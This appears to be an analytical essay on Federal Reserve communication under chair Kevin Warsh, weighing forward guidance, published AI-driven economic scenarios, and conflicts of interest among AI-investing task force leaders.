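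Warsh's example is 2021. The FOMC had said it would keep rates near zero until employment recovered fully and inflation was on course to run moderately above 2% for some time. Consumer price inflation passed 5% in mid-2021, but the committee didn't raise rates until March 2022. Warsh cites the economists Christina and David Romer, who concluded that guidance can make it harder to react quickly. The episode is good evidence against promises that suit only one expected path, but weaker evidence against scenarios, because a published scenario with high inflation and high interest rates might have made it easier for the committee to change course.

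Warsh also worries about what he calls a hall of mirrors, in which markets watch the Fed while the Fed watches markets. Suppose the Fed published the invented build-out scenario with its rate of 5.95%. Some investors would decide that the Fed was worried and demand higher yields on government bonds. Officials might then read the higher yields as independent evidence that inflation was coming, when investors had only reacted to the Fed's own scenario.

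In support, Warsh cites a 2002 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. In their model, people want to guess both correctly and what others will guess. They therefore give too much weight to a public announcement, which everybody has seen, and too little to what they know themselves, so a poor announcement can leave everyone worse off. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that even in that model, making an announcement slightly more accurate can do harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information, which means that its typical error is almost three times as large. The Fed may know that much less than an AI company about next year's models, but probably not that much less than the average bond trader about how those models will affect unemployment.

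Warsh also cites a 2026 paper on the dots by the Fed economist Eric Engstrom, and says there is some evidence that investors move away from old projections too slowly, which leads to predictable errors. They might also be slow to move away from an old AI scenario, although a set of scenarios with unemployment anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2% doesn't give them a single middle value to hold on to, as the dots do.

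A more basic objection to Bernanke's proposal comes from Warsh, who doubts that anyone understands the economy well enough to say in advance how the Fed should respond to new data. He said that using forecasts to illustrate those responses works "better in theory than in practice". This objection rules out publishing an interest rate for each AI scenario, but the Fed could still publish the economic numbers. In the same speech, Warsh said that investors should form their own expectations of output, employment and inflation. They could do that better if they knew what the staff had assumed about AI.

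### What silence costs

Spiro (2026), in *Silence isn’t golden for a world looking to Kevin Warsh’s Fed*, accepts that forward guidance often backfired but argues that it is the Fed's job to inform markets about the policy outlook, not the other way round. ABC News (2026) ran the headline *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates*. If lenders are less sure where rates are going, they may charge extra interest to cover the risk, and companies and home buyers would then pay more even if the Fed does nothing.

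The yield on two-year government bonds rose from 4% to 4.15% in the month after Warsh's first meeting as chair, according to Spiro, and yields rose again after his July press conference. This doesn't prove that silence was the cause, because investors also expected him to raise rates, and the committee did so in September.

Investors have also had some information since then. By mid-November, futures prices implied that a December increase was nearly certain, even though the chair had given no guidance. Rugaber reports that many of the other 18 participants had signalled support for further increases after October's inflation figures. Their comments helped investors and made the chair's silence matter less.

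Investors have a harder time when they don't know how the committee thinks. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*, describes analysts who were more alarmed that the Fed might be changing the frameworks it uses to set rates than by the loss of its usual hints. AI makes this worse, because investors who correctly forecast growth in a productivity boom still wouldn't know whether the Fed would cut or raise rates, and Warsh doesn't address this when he describes the boom.

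One of Warsh's five task forces is reviewing the Fed's communications, and its findings do not appear to be public yet. Its leaders are Peter Fisher of the University of Washington, former Brazilian central bank head Arminio Fraga, and former Bank of England governor Mervyn King, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026). The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Warsh said at a conference in Portugal on 1 July that the dots would stay in the short term and that he would not prejudge the outcome of the review.

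In the Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026), Steve Kamin, who worked at the Fed for more than three decades, predicts that the Fed may publish fewer projections. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, expects the group to look at the minutes and at whether every meeting needs a press conference.

King's record makes the result harder to predict. He was the Bank of England's chief economist when it introduced the fan charts in 1996, and he helped make the Bank much more open. *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), which he wrote with John Kay, argues that people often invent probabilities for events they don't understand, and that it is better to start by asking what is going on. Warsh cites the book in his Jackson Hole speech. King could well support publishing AI scenarios but oppose assigning them probabilities.

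### Cover for a decision already made

A sceptic might suspect that the scenarios exist to justify lower interest rates. Warsh argued before his appointment that AI would allow lower rates, and Spiro writes that Warsh built his candidacy on them to win Trump's nomination. Trump has called for a rate of 1%, according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). None of the three scenarios Warsh described in November includes high inflation, which would be the clearest reason to raise rates.

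His conduct so far doesn't fit this suspicion. He voted with the rest of the committee to raise rates in September. Spiro quotes a June report in which Citadel Securities said the chair's tough tone had surprised people who expected him to be determined to cut rates. Rugaber notes that the chair's November speech focused more on AI's dangers than his earlier ones.

The main test of the method will come if inflation falls. According to the Washington Examiner, the argument that AI allows lower rates seems to be on hold until the productivity task force reports. Officials could then use a favourable report and a shared boom scenario without numbers to justify almost any rate. Those who want higher rates could also misuse scenarios by discussing only the build-out.

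Warsh gave a partial answer at Jackson Hole, where he said that the task forces' recommendations would have "no bearing" on current decisions. His statement did not cover the staff's scenarios or decisions in 2027.

Publishing the interest rate for each scenario would help more than offering assurances. In the worked example, the rate is 4.2% in the shared boom and 0.15% after disappointment. If a committee considered only these two scenarios, it could justify a rate of 1% only by putting the chance of disappointment at 79%. Few people would say that in public unless they believed it. The staff should also publish the neutral rate they assume in each scenario, since changing it by half a point can turn a rate increase into a cut.

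If the Fed released its AI scenarios on fixed dates, such as every March and September, the chair could not release one just before a vote to support one side. The staff should also explain why they add or drop a scenario, because the change affects the weighted rate and outsiders could not see it if the list were secret.

### Advisers with money in AI

ABC News' *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) describes Andreessen, one of the productivity task force's three leaders, as a major investor in AI. Someone who owns shares in AI companies gains if the Fed's advisers announce that a boom is coming, whether or not it comes.

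It is less clear that this would push interest rates down. AI investors generally like low rates, but if Goolsbee is right about hype, an enthusiastic report could lead to higher rates. The greater danger is that the leaders play down the disappointment scenario, since lenders and investors would lose most if the Fed were unprepared for it.

The Fed's answer is procedural. The groups work independently and only advise the FOMC, and the Federal Reserve's *Task Forces* (2026) gives their mandate as "to follow the evidence". ABC News reports that most leaders of the five groups are prominent economists and business figures, and that Fed-watchers think Warsh wants to persuade his colleagues rather than impose changes on them. These are real safeguards against a bad recommendation, but they don't show the public what the leaders own.

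Access to unpublished scenarios could also give the task force leaders an unfair advantage in trading. They might learn, for example, that the staff expected heavy losses on data-centre debt. The Fed has strict trading rules for its own people, which it tightened in 2022 after a controversy over senior officials' trades. The Federal Reserve's *Ethics Values* lists banned investments, a minimum holding period and a trading blackout around FOMC meetings for people with confidential FOMC information. Judging by its title, the policy applies to committee participants and Fed staff, and the task force leaders are neither. The Fed should say whether the leaders have access to confidential FOMC information and, if so, which trading rules they follow.

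At a minimum, each leader could disclose the value of their holdings in AI companies in broad bands, including unvested shares from an employer. The group could publish any disagreement among its leaders and the evidence behind its conclusions, and the Fed's staff could publish their own assessment alongside. Excluding everyone with a financial stake would prevent more conflicts of interest, but the group would lose many of the people who know most about the technology.

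But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The Fed would therefore do better to extend its trading limits to the task force leaders than to rely on disclosure alone.
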